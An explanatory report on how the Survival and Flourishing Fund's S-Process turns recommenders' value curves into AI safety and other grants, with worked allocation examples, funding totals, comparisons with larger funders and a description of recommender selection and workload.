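# The Survival and Flourishing Fund's Recommender Process Compared with Theory-of-Impact Review

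## The fund, its donors, and what theory-of-impact review asks

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is a philanthropic program that began in 2019. It advises donors on grants to organizations working for the long-term survival and flourishing of humanity and other sentient life. Most of the money goes to AI safety, which is research and policy work intended to keep advanced AI systems from doing catastrophic harm. The main donor is Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype.

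SFF reaches its recommendations through the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process". For each round, it invites a small group of recommenders to read the applications. Each recommender estimates the value of each additional dollar given to an applicant, and an algorithm turns the estimates into proposed grants. A more familiar method, theory-of-impact review, is to ask how the money would lead to the intended good and check whether each step is believable. The two methods can lead to different conclusions about the same organization, which matters most to AI safety groups that the field's largest funders have declined to support.

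### Who holds the money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) describes itself as a "virtual fund" that collects applications, organizes their evaluation and posts the resulting recommendations on a website. It tells applicants that it "is not a grantmaking entity" (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2026), and someone else sends the money. Grants to charities typically come from a donor-advised fund, an account at a sponsoring charity where a donor deposits money and then recommends gifts from it. SFF keeps one under its own name at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and occasionally uses others.

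Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC) makes the grants to for-profit companies. These grants are "non-dilutive", meaning SFC takes no shares in return. SFC is a public benefit corporation, a company with a public purpose written into its charter, and its primary client is Tallinn. It also develops the evaluation software and runs the day-to-day operations for SFF's rounds.

A recommendation does not bind the donor, who remains free to fund things that the S-Process did not endorse. After making a recommendation, SFF asks for no reports, leaves any such requirement to the donor, and generally does not follow what grantees do. SFF itself therefore provides little evidence for judging the S-Process by its results.

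SFF calls the donors whose money it allocates in each round "funders." Tallinn has been the largest. Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, joined the four rounds of 2020 and 2021, and his grants in SFF's public list total just under $1 million, or roughly $250,000 a round. The Casey and Family Foundation is listed once in those years, for a $500,000 grant to Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs the discussion site LessWrong. In the second round of 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, was a funder alongside Tallinn, and the four grants listed under its name total about $1.5 million. Tallinn was the sole funder in 2024 and 2025. SFF lists two funders for the 2026 Main Round, Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

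### From a spreadsheet to a platform

SFF grew out of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that supports research on risks to humanity's survival. Andrew Critch, a UC Berkeley mathematician who co-founded BERI, established SFF with Tallinn's support and co-developed the S-Process, whose calculations ran in a spreadsheet in 2019. SFF's first money was a grant of approximately $2 million from BERI, which Tallinn's donations had financed. He therefore indirectly funded the earliest grants too, although they are listed under SFF's own account.

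According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Apply for Funding to do Speculative AI Safety Work*, Critch and Oliver Habryka, who leads Lightcone Infrastructure, later designed the process and software for Speculation Grants. These grants are faster and usually smaller than those made in a round, and one person can approve them before the round begins. Lightcone also worked on the wider system, and reports on the site of its grant platform, Lightcone Commons, that the algorithms and applications it developed with SFC, Critch and others have helped distribute more than $100 million through SFF and a second program, Lightspeed Grants.

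Lightspeed Grants ran alongside SFF's second round of 2023, with different recommenders but a similar pool of applicants and Tallinn again as the largest funder. This overlap created a risk of paying twice for the same need, so the organizers settled the Lightspeed amounts first and entered them into the SFF round, where recommenders could see how much each applicant was already due to receive. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), Lightspeed accounted for $9.62 million of the $21.29 million in that round's announcement, slightly more than SFF's own S-Process recommended.

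Lightcone Commons, which opened in 2026, extends the method to other donors. Funders can inspect applications and simulated grants before committing money, and two funders who want the same project split its cost in proportion to their giving in that round. Lightcone Infrastructure, which builds the software, also receives a large amount of money through it. It has the largest listed sum of any organization in SFF's 2026 Main Round, about $3.7 million, including a Matching Pledge that the funder pays only as the recipient raises money elsewhere. This doesn't prove favoritism, since funders and recommenders decide the amounts, but it does show how small the field is.

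### What the yearly totals include

The sums below come from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* for the years up to 2024 and from its later announcements for the last two years.

| Year | Announced rounds | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Fourth quarter: $2.01M | $2.0M |
| 2020 | $1.82M and $3.625M | $5.4M |
| 2021 | $9.756M and $9.609M | $19.4M |
| 2022 | $8.063M and $10M | $18.1M |
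| 2023 | $21M and $21.29M (with Lightspeed Grants) | $42.3M |
| 2024 | $19.86M, plus $4.1M for a hardware round | $24.0M |
| 2025 | $34.92M | $34.9M |
| 2026 | $63.64M (Main Round only) | $63.6M so far |

SFF reports yearly totals of about $2 million for 2019, $41 million for 2024 and $35 million for 2025, which do not always match these sums. The 2025 figures agree apart from rounding, but the difference for 2024 is large. Even the gap between $19.86 million and $24 million needs explaining. SFF ran a separate round that year for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", devices built into AI hardware to enforce limits on how people use it.

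That still leaves about $17 million. The most likely source is the Initiative Committee, which SFF set up in 2024 to make grants on its own initiative, without applications and outside the S-Process. Speculation Grants may add to the difference, because money already paid out still counts even if the recommenders later propose less. For example, before the second round of 2023 finished, Tallinn gave $1 million to Max Tegmark's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The S-Process then recommended $223,000 for the same group. The $1 million grant stood, and the announced total included the excess. In all, the 2023 total included $2.51 million in such payments beyond what the S-Process recommended.

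A yearly total is therefore a fair measure of how much money moved through SFF and related programs, but it poorly reflects how much the recommenders allocated through their pooled judgment. The round totals measure that better, though the Lightspeed money has to be subtracted from the 2023 figures.

SFF has usually distributed more than it forecast. It expected $14–28 million for the 2026 Main Round, but the round ended at more than twice the top of that range. SFF also planned $2–4 million for each of three smaller themed rounds, on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement.

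The annual cycle now takes six to eight months from announcement to recommendations. SFF accepts applications all year, but each round has a cutoff. The cutoff for the 2026 Main Round was April 22, and applicants then had until May 6 to obtain a Speculation Grant, which guarantees a place in the round. The recommenders work in a main group and two groups with special emphases. They read and discuss the applications over the following months and revise their numbers until the end of the last meeting. SFF planned to announce the Main Round's results in September and pay the grants before the end of the year. Applicants who receive no recommendation get no feedback, but they may apply again and will probably face different recommenders.

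### Theory-of-impact review

In theory-of-impact review, a funder asks grant applicants to state the causal steps from the money to the intended good, then judges how plausible those steps are. The term covers a range of related practices, and funders differ in how formally they apply them.

Suppose a group asks for $300,000 to build a test of whether an AI model can help an untrained person make a dangerous pathogen. The group might argue that the grant would pay two engineers for a year to produce a reliable test. AI companies would then run the test before releasing a model, and a company that saw a bad result would add safeguards or hold the model back, so fewer people would get dangerous help. A reviewer checks each step, asking whether two engineers can build the test in a year, why a company would adopt an outsider's test, and whether a bad result would delay a release. If companies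 probably wouldn't run the test, the proposal is weak however good the engineers are, because every later step depends on companies running it.

SFF's applicants also have to think about such things. An organization that submits several applications must give each one a distinct team, budget and "plan for impact". A recommender can read that plan as skeptically as any other reviewer. Unlike theory-of-impact review, however, SFF settles grants using the recommender's estimate of what the next dollar is worth, and its algorithm uses no score for the plan's plausibility. The estimate may rest on the plan, the record of the people involved, or a hunch about a neglected subject.

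### SFF beside the larger funders

Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder of AI safety. Moskovitz and Cari Tuna supply most of its money through their foundation, Good Ventures. Coefficient also works on many other causes, and its giving across all causes, including AI, exceeded $1 billion in 2025, according to *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026).

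Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and building the field, with more than $1 billion expected for 2026. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. Its largest AI safety grant to date, $160 million for the new research organization Resolution, is two and a half times the size of SFF's entire 2026 Main Round.

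Other funders have grown too. In the table below, the SFF row uses SFF's own announcements, and the other rows use estimates from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest for people seeking or giving money in the field.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026, expected |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351M | over $1,000M |
| Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to large donors | $60M | $350M |
| OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M |
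| Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit | $30M | $100M |
| SFF | $34.9M | $63.6M (Main Round) |

The 2026 estimates are rough. The one for Longview, for example, doubles half a year's growth in a running total on its website. Some dollars may also appear in two rows, since these funders give through one another. Still, the order of magnitude is clear enough. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) counts about $29 million of SFF's 2025 money as going to AI, or one dollar for every twelve from Coefficient. In 2026 the ratio will be nearer one to sixteen, even if the whole Main Round is counted as AI safety. It should not be, because the round also includes longevity research and work on food supply after disasters.

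But SFF is big compared with funds that specialize in small grants. For years, individual researchers and new projects often applied first to the Long-Term Future Fund, which has made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total. SFF recommended about that much in 2025 alone. EA Funds, the Long-Term Future Fund's parent, is now closing it and opening a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, with a seed grant of about $1 million.

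The 2026 round also made SFF's funding less distinct from Coefficient's. If the paired amounts in SFF's grant list follow the order in which it names the two donors, about $29 million of the Main Round came from Moskovitz and about $34 million, including Matching Pledges, from Tallinn. On that reading, nearly half the money came from the fortune that finances most of Coefficient's grants. Through 2025, an SFF grant to an organization that Coefficient had declined came from a different donor. From 2026, such a grant may also be Moskovitz's money, so one has to check the individual grant to see who funded it.

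## How value curves become grant amounts

A recommender's estimates for an applicant form a value curve, which falls as the applicant's total funding grows. The algorithm allocates the budget in small steps, each going to the applicant with the highest current value on one recommender's curves. The arithmetic is simple, but combining several recommenders' estimates is difficult because the result depends on whose curves the algorithm uses at each step and what the other recommenders have already funded.

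### Drawing a curve

In 2021 each recommender entered three inputs into the software for each applicant: the value of the first dollar, the total at which a further dollar would be worth nothing, and the bend of the line between those points. With a straight line, if the first dollar was worth 10 and the value reached zero at $400,000, a dollar at the halfway point was worth 5. A recommender could also bend the line outward, so that the value stayed high for longer and then dropped steeply.

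A later version lets recommenders draw any curve that never rises. This restriction keeps the calculation easy because, if each dollar to an applicant is worth no more than the one before it, the algorithm can always take the best next step without missing a better one that comes after a poor one.

Some needs don't fit such a curve. A group might need $150,000 to hire anyone, which makes the last of those dollars far more valuable than the first. The recommender then has to spread the value of the hire evenly over the $150,000, and the algorithm may stop partway, leaving the group with too little to hire anyone.

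### The allocation rule

Let v_ij(G_j) be the value that recommender i places on the next dollar to applicant j, where G_j is what j has received so far from all recommenders. On i's turn, the algorithm gives $1,000 to the applicant with the highest v_ij(G_j). Because G_j includes other recommenders' money, a recommender whose favorite has already received plenty funds their next choice instead.

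Funders have similar curves for recommenders. Let w_i(R_i) be the value a funder places on sending the next dollar through recommender i, who has directed R_i so far. Each step then involves two choices:

1. The algorithm picks the recommender with the highest w_i(R_i).
2. It gives $1,000 to that recommender's best applicant, the one with the highest v_ij(G_j).

It adds the $1,000 to both running totals and repeats until the budget runs out.

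Published descriptions disagree about the first choice. When the Survival and Flourishing Fund announced the second round of 2023, it described an algorithm "taking turns" among the recommenders "in succession". Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who was a recommender in the second round of 2021, also described automatic turns of $1,000. But someone involved in one part of the process recalled that each funder passes $1,000 to the recommender with the highest value, who passes it to an applicant. A developer of the software described a graph of a recommender's curves, on which each proposal accumulates money as one moves down from the highest value.

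These procedures give the same result for a single recommender, because repeatedly taking the best remaining step funds the same dollars as sweeping down from the top until the money is gone. The results can differ when there are several recommenders. Strict rotation would give everyone the same amount to direct, but Mowshowitz reported that the most heavily funded recommender in 2021 directed about twice as much as the least, excluding money held for later. Funders' curves explain that gap, so the two-choice rule is probably the more accurate description, and "taking turns" is a loose summary of it. A single sweep across everyone's curves would require all the recommenders to use the same scale, which they don't. Some of the differences between the descriptions may also reflect changes to the process, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund frequently alters between rounds.

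Oliver Habryka of Lightcone Infrastructure, who helped build the S-Process, described it more simply in a 2026 conversation with Austin Chen (*Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*). Each recommender ranks the organizations in the order they should be funded, and the software works down the list. The list has to extend well beyond the amount the recommender expects to direct, because a funder may send more or other recommenders may fund the first choices.

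### A worked example

Suppose two recommenders, A and B, have $300,000 to divide among three applicants, X, Y and Z. To keep the example short, the steps are $50,000 instead of $1,000. Each invented value below is for an additional $50,000 to the same applicant.

| Recommender and applicant | 1st $50,000 | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A on X | 10 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| A on Y | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
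| A on Z | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B on X | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| B on Y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B on Z | 10 | 7 | 5 | 3 |

The recommenders take alternate turns, starting with A:

1. A gives the first block to X, at a value of 10.
2. B would now get only 6 from a second block to X, so B gives a first block to Z, at 10.
3. A gives X its second block, at 7.
4. B gives Z its second block, at 7.
5. A would get 3 from another block to X and 4 from a first block to Y, so Y receives it.
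6. B would get 4 from X and 5 from Z, so Z receives its third block.

X receives $100,000, Y $50,000 and Z $150,000. Starting with B gives the same totals. B valued X's first block at 8 but paid nothing toward X because A funded that block first. A list of who paid for what can therefore hide much of an applicant's support.

The funder can run the same curves again with a different division of authority:

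| Who directs the $300,000 | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B in turn | $100,000 | $50,000 | $150,000 |
| A alone | $150,000 | $150,000 | $0 |
| B alone | $150,000 | $0 | $150,000 |
| The average of their curves | $150,000 | $0 | $150,000 |

SFF calls such runs "counterfactual delegation scenarios". Each one shows what grants would result if the funder relied on the recommenders in a particular way. Here, a funder choosing between A alone and B alone doesn't need an opinion about X, which gets $150,000 either way. The funder only has to choose between Y and Z, and can read what A and B wrote about those two.

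In these runs, a recommender can also direct a lot of money without changing much. Suppose B takes two turns after each one of A's. A then directs $100,000, all of it to X, and B gives $150,000 to Z and $50,000 to X. The totals are the same as if B had directed all $300,000, because B would have given X the other $100,000 if A had not.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) describes one such exercise with real curves, in which the organizers simulated budgets $5 million and $15 million larger than the actual one. Jaan Tallinn's curves for the recommenders covered only the first $5 million, so the organizers had to extrapolate for the other $10 million, which they divided among the recommenders in proportion to those curves.

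The two scenarios divided the extra money differently. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), which tests what AI systems can do, would have received $220,000 more in the smaller scenario and $1.21 million more in the larger. The charity SecureBio would have received $780,000 more and $950,000 more, respectively. Most of SecureBio's increase would thus have come from the first $5 million, while most of METR's would have come from money beyond that. A donor adding $5 million would therefore want a different list from a donor adding $15 million, and a single ranking of organizations can't provide both.

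The funder's choice among recommenders can greatly affect how much money each one directs. In the 2025 round, the three recommenders in the Freedom Track, which emphasizes avoiding concentrations of authority, directed $13.99 million, against a planned $2–4 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $14.97 million from the six Main Track recommenders and $1.8 million from the three in the Fairness Track, which emphasizes empowering the disempowered. On average, a Freedom recommender directed about $4.7 million, a Main recommender $2.5 million and a Fairness recommender $0.6 million. Tallinn's preferences probably explain much of that spread, but a recommender who saw fewer grants worth making would also have directed less.

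### Holding money back, matching and final adjustments

In 2021 the applicants included a virtual organization called "hold". Money that a recommender gave to it went back to the funders for later rounds. With this option, a recommender stops making grants once every remaining grant is worth less to them than holding the money. In the example, suppose A values holding money at a constant 3.5. If A directs the whole budget, X gets $100,000, Y gets $50,000 and the other $150,000 goes back to the funders. When A and B take turns, adding hold changes nothing, because each of their six blocks is worth at least 4.

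Similarly, Mowshowitz reported that any one of the six recommenders in the 2021 round would have returned a substantial part of the $9.6 million if given all of it. Together they spent almost all of it, because each had different organizations to add. The amount a round distributes therefore depends partly on how varied its recommenders are.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) introduced Matching Pledges in 2025 to draw in outside donors. SFF's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* explains that these pledges require the algorithm to run twice. The first run ignores matching and produces a provisional amount for each applicant. The algorithm then uses the recommenders' curves to calculate the value of that amount alone and the expected value once outside donations are included. It divides the second value by the first to get a "leverage multiplier" and multiplies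 every recommender's curve for that applicant by this number. It then runs the allocation again.

Suppose the example's budget is $350,000 and A takes the extra turn. A now values a third block to X and a second block to Y equally, at 3, and the tie goes to X. Y's provisional amount is $50,000, worth 4 to A and nothing to B. If Y has asked for all its money as a one-to-one match and SFF expects it to raise the full $50,000, Y would have $100,000, worth 4 + 3 = 7. Its multiplier is 7 ÷ 4 = 1.75. In the second run, Y's second block is worth 3 × 1.75 = 5.25 to A, so A's extra $50,000 goes to Y instead of X.

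An applicant can increase its boost by accepting a less generous matching rate. If SFF gives $0.25 for each outside dollar, the applicant must raise four times as much outside money to receive the full pledge as it would under a one-to-one match. The multiplier is therefore larger, provided the applicant can plausibly raise that money. But the calculation may credit the pledge with donations that would have come anyway. SFF matches gifts from donors who had never heard of the pledge, and gifts promised before SFF announced it, as long as the money arrives after the announcement. An applicant that already expects outside donations can therefore gain priority without attracting new ones.

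The funder can still change the amounts after the algorithm calculates them. SFF's announcements for the second round of 2023 and for 2024 and 2025 all mention final adjustments by the funders. The announcements list the final recommendations but not the value curves behind them, so an outsider can't tell how much of a particular grant came from the algorithm and how much from the funder's adjustments. Habryka sees the ability to make these adjustments as the main attraction for donors, because a donor who finds the recommenders' reasoning weak can give less, or nothing.

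### Averages and the problem of scale

The Synthetic Mean Recommender is a simulated participant whose curves average those of the human recommenders. The Survival and Flourishing Fund first described it in the *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). It accounted for $1.69 million of the recommended money in 2024 and $3.58 million in 2025, about a tenth of the total each year. Habryka also mentioned an AI recommender, but the announcements for those years don't attribute any money to one.

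Through averaging, an applicant that several recommenders like but none puts near the top can still get a grant. In 2024, the European policy group Pour Demain received $70,000, The Future Society $97,000 and Columbia University's History Lab $27,000 entirely through the average. In 2025, some of the largest grants included no money from the average. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-established AI safety group, was due $1.56 million from the Freedom Track and nothing from the average. The other recommenders may still have valued the institute. If the average is applied using the same running totals as everyone else's allocations, the institute may already have been well funded when the average's turn came.

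Averaging also lets a recommender control the result by entering larger numbers, a problem that turn-taking avoids. The recommenders share no unit of value, so A's 10 may represent a much smaller benefit than B's 10. This doesn't affect turn-taking, because the algorithm compares A's numbers only with each other. If all of A's values were multiplied by ten, turn-taking would produce the same grants. Under averaging, X would still get $150,000, but the other $150,000 would move from Z to Y, matching the allocation A alone would have chosen.

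The original example contains a little of this effect. B's values add up to 45 and A's to 30, which helps explain why the average agrees with B. Scaling both sets to the same total before averaging gives X $150,000, Z $100,000 and Y $50,000.

SFF seems to have recognized the problem. In its 2024 announcement, it described an "equal weighted average" of the recommenders' curves, but in 2025 it said that the weights gave each recommender "an equal amount of influence". The new wording suggests a correction for scale, though SFF gives no formula. It could scale the curves so that each recommender's values have the same total, or so that each recommender's favorite has the same value. These two methods can produce different grants.

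Scale is also a problem within a single recommender's curves. Mowshowitz thought honest estimates should differ by orders of magnitude, since some organizations may do a hundred times as much good per dollar as others. In 2021 none of the recommenders entered values that far apart, and they mostly ranked the applicants and spaced their values moderately.

Using moderate numbers in value curves changes the grants even under turn-taking. Suppose a recommender draws straight lines for two applicants, both reaching zero at $1 million, and values the first dollar at 10 for the first applicant and 4 for the second. The first applicant gets $600,000 before the second gets anything. If the recommender believes the first dollar is actually worth 1,000 for the first applicant and 4 for the second, the first should get $996,000 before the second gets anything. Moderate numbers spread money more widely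 than the recommender's stated beliefs would justify. That may be a sensible hedge for someone who has spent a few hours on an application and doubts their own estimate, even though they hedge out of habit rather than by working out how much to hedge.

### Why it paid to ask for more

The straight-line default of 2021 favored large requests. Suppose a recommender's money runs out at a cutoff value c, meaning that dollars worth more than c get funded and dollars worth less do not. If an applicant's first dollar is worth a and its line reaches zero at L, the grant is:

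grant = L × (1 − c/a)

If a recommender values the first dollar to each applicant at 10 and the cutoff is 5, an applicant whose useful funding ends at $100,000 gets $50,000, and one whose useful funding ends at $1 million gets $500,000. Doubling L, the amount at which useful funding ends, doubles the grant if the cutoff stays the same.

Mowshowitz described the trouble this caused for a group that could use $200,000 and had no plans beyond that. A straight line ending at $200,000 would give it only half that amount at the same cutoff. The recommender could bend the line sharply, or accept some story about further spending and move the end point to $400,000. The second option gives the group $200,000 if the cutoff is 5, but $320,000 if it is 2. In both cases the recommender is choosing inputs to reach a desired grant rather than to show what they believe.

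He concluded that applicants would do better to ask for a lot of money if they could make a credible case for spending it. A smaller request was more likely to be funded in full, but recommenders had to set some maximum, and the size of the request influenced it. He also worried that an organization that received more than it needed would feel pressure to spend the excess and grow, because unspent money might make its next application look weaker.

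Free-form curves remove the mechanical part of this advantage. A recommender can now keep the value at 10 up to $200,000 and then drop it to zero, and the group gets its full $200,000 at any cutoff below 10. But the recommender still has to decide where to put the drop. Recommenders have many applications to read and little time for each, so the applicant's own figure is still the easiest starting point.

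### Letting someone else pay

Because every recommender's money counts toward the same total, each can gain by leaving a shared favorite to the others. In the alternating example with its $300,000 budget, suppose A pretends that the first two blocks to X are worth only 2.5 each and that later ones are worth nothing. A then funds Y on its first two turns. By then B has funded Z once and X is still unfunded, so B pays for X's first block and A pays for the second.

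The table below adds up each recommender's true values for the resulting grants, whoever paid for them. In the last row, B understates X in the same way.

| Who understates X | X | Y | Z | Worth to A | Worth to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $100,000 | $50,000 | $150,000 | 21 | 36 |
| A | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | 24 | 31 |
| A and B | $50,000 | $100,000 | $150,000 | 17 | 30 |

When only A does it, X gets the same amount as before, but Z, which B cares about and A doesn't, gets less. When both do it, each expecting the other to fund X, their shared favorite loses half its money and both are worse off than if they had been honest.

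Mowshowitz saw many opportunities for this in 2021. Several recommenders often agreed on roughly how much an organization deserved, and whoever ranked it highest funded it, leaving less for that person's other choices. Late in the round, the software showed everyone roughly what the final grants would be, so the effect of changing a curve was easy to see. He still decided to enter his real views as far as possible, and believed the others did the same. Recommenders also had practical reasons to behave well, since the funders could send less money through anyone who abused the process and could decline to invite that person again.

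His account is encouraging but limited evidence. It comes from one participant in one round, and an understated curve looks just like a lukewarm opinion. Recommenders also had less reason to understate in 2021 than they would in a tighter round. Understating X helps A only if A has another use for the money saved, and the 2021 recommenders were short of grants they wanted to make. By 2025 the simulations allocated another $15 million, so money saved on a shared favorite could go to other grants.

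Mowshowitz suggested that before recommenders take their turns, a common pot should fund any organization that most of them would fund if each controlled the whole budget. With six recommenders, one person understating an organization's value would rarely change whether most of them agreed, so there would be little to gain from it. The Synthetic Mean Recommender also funds organizations with broad support, but it directs only about a tenth of the money and takes turns alongside the individual recommenders instead of going before them.

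Habryka told Chen that funders should check whether anyone has ranked an organization low because they expected others to pay, and this is one reason he wants funders to move last. Funders can read the recommenders' notes and review recordings of their discussions. These records could expose a recommender who praised an organization in a meeting and then gave it a low curve, but one who kept quiet about the organization would be much harder to catch.

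## How recommenders are chosen and reach their judgments

In the S-Process, one recommender can fund an applicant that nobody else supports, so the choice of recommenders strongly affects which grants are made. In 2021, Jaan Tallinn chose them with some input from the other funders. He asked people he thought would do the job well whether they wanted to take part, then selected the final group using a few rules of thumb and some randomness. Zvi Mowshowitz, one of the six recommenders, recalled that Tallinn wanted a variety of perspectives and a mix of new and returning participants. For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) drew up a list of candidates with the funders and invited people from it. SFF doesn't say whether the selection is still partly random.

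Recommenders can stay anonymous. Half of them did in 2021, when the named ones were Mowshowitz, Oliver Habryka and Beth Barnes. The Survival and Flourishing Fund named six of its twelve recommenders in 2024 and nine of twelve in 2025:

| Track | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main (6 seats) | Scott Alexander, Benjamin Todd, Deger Turan | Malo Bourgon, Nathan Labenz, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Nate Soares |
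| Freedom (3 seats) | Zvi Mowshowitz, Nell Watson | Zvi Mowshowitz, Nell Watson |
| Fairness (3 seats) | Irene Solaiman | Bálint Gyevnár, Atoosa Kasirzadeh, Irene Solaiman |

Mowshowitz, Watson and Solaiman served in both years, all on the smaller tracks. None of the named Main Track recommenders served in both years, although an anonymous one may have.

People who know the field well enough to judge it often have ties to the applicants. In 2021 the recommenders looked through the list of applications and declared their conflicts of interest, and the group voted on each conflict at its first meeting. A recommender with a conflict could answer questions about the applicant but otherwise stayed out of the discussion and could not fund that applicant.

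Recusal does limited harm to an applicant because any other recommender can still fund it. In 2025 Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sat on the Main Track. That track recommended only $46,000 for the institute, and nearly all the rest of its recommended funding came from the Freedom Track. If the 2021 rule still applied, Soares could not have directed any of this money. The rule is less effective against looser ties. Mowshowitz concluded in 2021 that applicants gained from associating with insiders, as long as the link stopped short of a clear conflict of interest.

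### Tallinn's priorities and the three tracks

Recommenders are supposed to judge applicants by the funder's goals rather than their own. Tallinn publishes his philanthropic priorities, and SFF includes guidance from him when it announces a round. In 2021 the stated goal was long-term survival and flourishing as the funders understood it, which left much open to interpretation. Tallinn was available to answer questions. In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka (2026) writes that Tallinn has tended to recruit people he respects who see the world quite differently, then give them a lot of latitude. The resulting grants range from AI safety to longevity research and a campaign to give rivers legal rights.

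The Survival and Flourishing Fund added the Freedom and Fairness tracks in 2024. Its *Application Announcement* for that year describes the Main Track as the earlier process under a new name. Applicants can flag an application for either new track, but recommenders on all three tracks can evaluate and fund any eligible application.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *S-Process Tracks* (2026) gives a political reason for having separate fairness and freedom tracks. Some values have their main supporters on the left or the right, so a group that looks for bipartisan agreement may neglect them even if everyone would benefit. SFF calls a society fair when morally arbitrary facts don't avoidably determine people's chances in life, and free when people can pursue their goals without fear of arbitrary interference from those in power. SFF wants strong proponents of each value to judge the applications,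 but doesn't intend either track to support left-wing or right-wing politics in general.

A Main Track recommender who strongly supported freedom could have funded such projects alone, without a separate panel. The tracks add guaranteed seats for such recommenders and some protection from a larger group that might talk them out of their views.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) described a drawback of that protection in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round*. He could compare notes with only the two other Freedom recommenders, which made it hard to divide up more than 100 applications. He also found it unclear what promoting freedom required. For example, light regulation of AI now might prevent harsher regulation later, so a project that restricts people in the short term could leave them freer later. The organizers told him to give freedom some extra weight but still consider everything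 else. Few applications made a strong case for promoting freedom, so he favored the ones that did and otherwise funded what he thought best.

The other Freedom and Fairness recommenders seem to have interpreted their instructions just as loosely. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund reported that recommenders had crossed track boundaries so often that the distinctions between tracks had become less meaningful. Applications flagged for freedom alone received $1.11 million that year, less than a tenth of what the Freedom recommenders directed. The Freedom track is better understood as three more judges with a particular outlook than as a budget for freedom projects.

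Each theme round in 2026 has its own recommenders, who see only applications to that theme. The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to pick recommenders with relevant expertise and hoped to reach organizations that earlier rounds had rarely supported. The climate and animal rounds favor work involving AI but don't require it. The self-enhancement round is more directly connected to AI, because its organizers hope that people with enhanced intelligence could keep pace with it. Applicants to the theme rounds fill in an additional form. A Speculator, one of the people who approve Speculation Grants, can also send an application to a theme round if it seems to have a better chance there.

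The 2024 hardware round also covered only one topic. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists four recommenders, including Matthew "Vaniver" Gray and Richard Mallah. The Future of Life Institute and Blake Borgeson joined Tallinn as funders.

### From 200 applications to a final set of curves

A recommender in the 2026 Main Round started with about 200 applications, up from about 120 the year before. SFF requires recommenders to skim every application that has received a Speculation Grant. They may add an application that hasn't, but whoever adds it must evaluate it. The organizers asked recommenders to make a first pass in one hour, or about 18 seconds per application, and to score each from 0 to 4 for how much it deserved a closer look.

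Recommenders then used the software to claim applications for deeper investigation. Each had to form an opinion on at least 50 applications, which meant drawing a value curve and writing some kind of note for each. An AI tool compared the notes with a checklist of seven features that had made earlier notes useful, and suggested improvements. Habryka believes that each application is investigated by at least one recommender, even if the other eleven pass it over.

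Recommenders meet to compare views. At the first meeting in 2021, the group reviewed the schedule and conflicts of interest, and recommenders said which organizations they wanted to investigate. Everyone entered a first set of curves before the second meeting, where the software highlighted disagreements as possible topics and the recommenders voted on which discussions would be most valuable. A third, optional meeting and the last meeting followed the same pattern, and the organizers locked the numbers at the last one.

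A wide gap between two recommenders' curves may mean that one knows something the other doesn't, but not every wide gap is worth discussing. If one recommender values an applicant's first dollar at 6 and another at 1, and neither expects to have money for anything below 8, discussing the gap matters only if it could raise one of their values to 8 or higher. This is presumably why the group voted on topics instead of working down a list of disagreements. Mowshowitz recalled that the recommenders increasingly concentrated on decisions that could plausibly change a grant, and that they corrected clear mistakes in their other estimates without thinking hard about them.

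A skeptic in these discussions cannot veto a grant. To shrink one, the skeptic mainly has to persuade its supporters to lower their curves, or persuade the funder to send less money through those supporters.

### How much investigation stands behind a grant

Mowshowitz described his work on the $9.6 million round in 2021 as four long meetings, several private conversations with other recommenders, many hours of reading, and calls with some applicants. It felt to him like a lot of work, but also far too little for the sum involved.

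To save time, the recommenders relied on their existing opinions of people. Mowshowitz described the usual evaluation as a series of filters, including whether the recommenders knew the people involved, whether they could trust them, and whether the plan could backfire. A vague remark doubting someone's competence could seriously hurt an applicant's chances. SFF has no formal connection to effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good with limited resources, but most of the money went to organizations with explicit links to it. Mowshowitz attributed this largely to the reputations and relationships recommenders brought with them. Money was plentiful that year, so an applicant who passed the filters usually got some.

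By 2024 there were many good applicants and not enough money to fund them all. Mowshowitz had more than twice as many applications as in 2021, and their average quality was higher, but he had no more time. He compared the work to blitz chess, with about $1 million depending on his decisions alone. For most organizations, he read the application once, looked at a few links, and assigned a rough value. He still tried to get these values right because the Synthetic Mean Recommender would use them. For the more promising organizations, he wrote to people who might know more and sometimes called the applicant. Most calls lasted 30 to 60 minutes, and he rarely spent longer than that on an organization outside calls and meetings.

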